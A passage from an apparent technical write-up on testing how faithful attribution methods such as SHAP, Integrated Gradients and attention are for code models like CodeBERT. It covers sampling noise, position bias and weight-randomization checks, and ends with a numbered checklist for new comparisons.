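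Redundancy can lower the scores of a minimal fragment's tokens, but it shouldn't reduce them all to zero. The fragment has to be necessary, so the tokens left after its removal can't fully replace it. Scoring all occurrences of a name as a single feature would test this explanation. If coverage then rises mainly in programs with repeated names, redundancy was part of the problem.

Sampling noise is the other common explanation. Suppose a prediction requires all seven tokens of a fragment and nothing else. In any random order, the token that completes the fragment gets all the credit. After ten random orders, the chance that all seven tokens have received credit is only 10%. After thirty, it is 93%. For a function of 76 tokens, thirty orders take about 2,300 model runs, which is manageable for one prediction but requires a lot of compute for tens of thousands.

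Kancharla found that KernelSHAP's scores varied noticeably between runs, even on short sentences. Noise can't fully explain SHAP's results on code, though, because pure noise would rank tokens randomly, and SHAP did worse than random at some cut-offs. On CodeBERT, the top 50% of tokens by SHAP score included only 40% of the fragment tokens, so something must have systematically lowered the fragment tokens' scores. Running SHAP twice with different random seeds would show how much of the ranking is noise. Comparing the average of many runs with the minimal fragments would show how much error remains once the noise is averaged out.

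### Preferences for positions and token types

A method can also favour certain positions or tokens regardless of what the model does. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) tested this on sequences of 20 tokens, such as random mixtures of full stops and commas, with random labels so that there was nothing to learn. They trained BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, ten times on each of three such datasets and recorded which token each attribution method ranked first.

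Since no position was informative, a method without bias should choose all 20 positions about equally often. Kamp and colleagues measured the distance from this even distribution on a scale from 0 to 1. On BERT, it was 0.39 to 0.53 for plain gradients, 0.19 to 0.26 for SHAP and 0.11 to 0.23 for Integrated Gradients. On the mixtures of full stops and commas, plain gradients were strongly biased towards the first position in ModernBERT. Integrated Gradients chose positions more evenly but chose full stops more often than commas.

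Part of this bias may come from the models, because a network can respond more strongly to some positions even after training on random labels. But the methods disagreed about the same models, so the methods must contribute too. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the method that differed most from the others also had the least even distribution of positions.

The usual deletion tests didn't reveal the bias. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness were close to zero for every method, including plain gradients. This makes sense, since deleting a token can't change much when the model has learned nothing. Good results on these tests therefore don't rule out a bias.

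Kamp and colleagues then trained the same models to recognize statements about causes in real text. Each positive example had three causal sentences, which they arranged in all six possible orders. If position played no role, the top-ranked word would have appeared in each position equally often. For BERT, the methods slightly favoured the last sentence, especially in examples without causal statements. ModernBERT was less biased overall.

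The study didn't include attention or code, but attention has position biases of its own. Kamp and colleagues cite Xiao and colleagues, who found that language models attend heavily to the first tokens of their input, whatever those tokens mean. In code, a position bias can help or hurt by accident, because declarations tend to come early in a function and return statements late. A preference for punctuation would hurt more, since most fragments consist mainly of names. Training a code model on random labels and recording the position and type of each top-ranked token would measure both biases.

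### Randomizing the model's weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested whether explanations depend on what a model has learned. It replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, starting at the output layer, and recomputed the explanations. Some methods produced nearly the same picture as before, so those pictures reflect the input or the network's structure rather than what the model learned.

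For code, the randomized model also provides a chance level. If attention favours long lines or frequent tokens for reasons unrelated to training, it will favour them in a randomized model too. Only coverage above that level can count as evidence that the method finds what the model learned. The same control is necessary for Integrated Gradients, because with a zero baseline, tokens with long embedding vectors can rank high even when the gradients are meaningless.

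LineVul's line scores come from attention in the first layer of CodeBERT, which had already learned attention patterns before it was trained to detect vulnerabilities. These scores can be compared with first-layer attention from the original CodeBERT. If the original ranks the vulnerable lines about as well, LineVul's scores are weak evidence of what the detector learned from its vulnerability training.

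### Checks for a new comparison

Sarpong and Commey argue that attribution scores are meaningful only relative to the assumptions behind them, and recommend reporting those assumptions with every result. The checks below start with those that need no new explanations, so a simple test can expose a problem before a more demanding one begins.

1. State the exact SHAP variant, baseline, number of steps or samples, explained output, attention layer and treatment of negative scores.
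2. Convert every method's scores to the same unit before making any cut. For code2vec, this means adding up path weights per token first. Leave out padding and special markers.
3. Calculate the chance level for each program and average the results. Add a ranking by line length for tests on lines, and a ranking with names first for tests on tokens.
4. Sort the scores both with their signs and by absolute value, and report average coverage alongside full coverage.
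5. For Integrated Gradients, check that the scores add up to the difference between the two outputs, and increase the number of steps if they don't.
6. Repeat Integrated Gradients and SHAP with at least three baselines, such as zero embeddings, mask tokens and padding tokens, and report all the results.
7. Run sampling methods again with new random seeds. If the ranking changes substantially, use more samples.
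8. Randomize the model's weights and compute every method's coverage again.
9. Retrain the model with a planted name and check which methods find it. This costs the most, but it is the only check on the list where the researcher knows in advance what the model should rely on.
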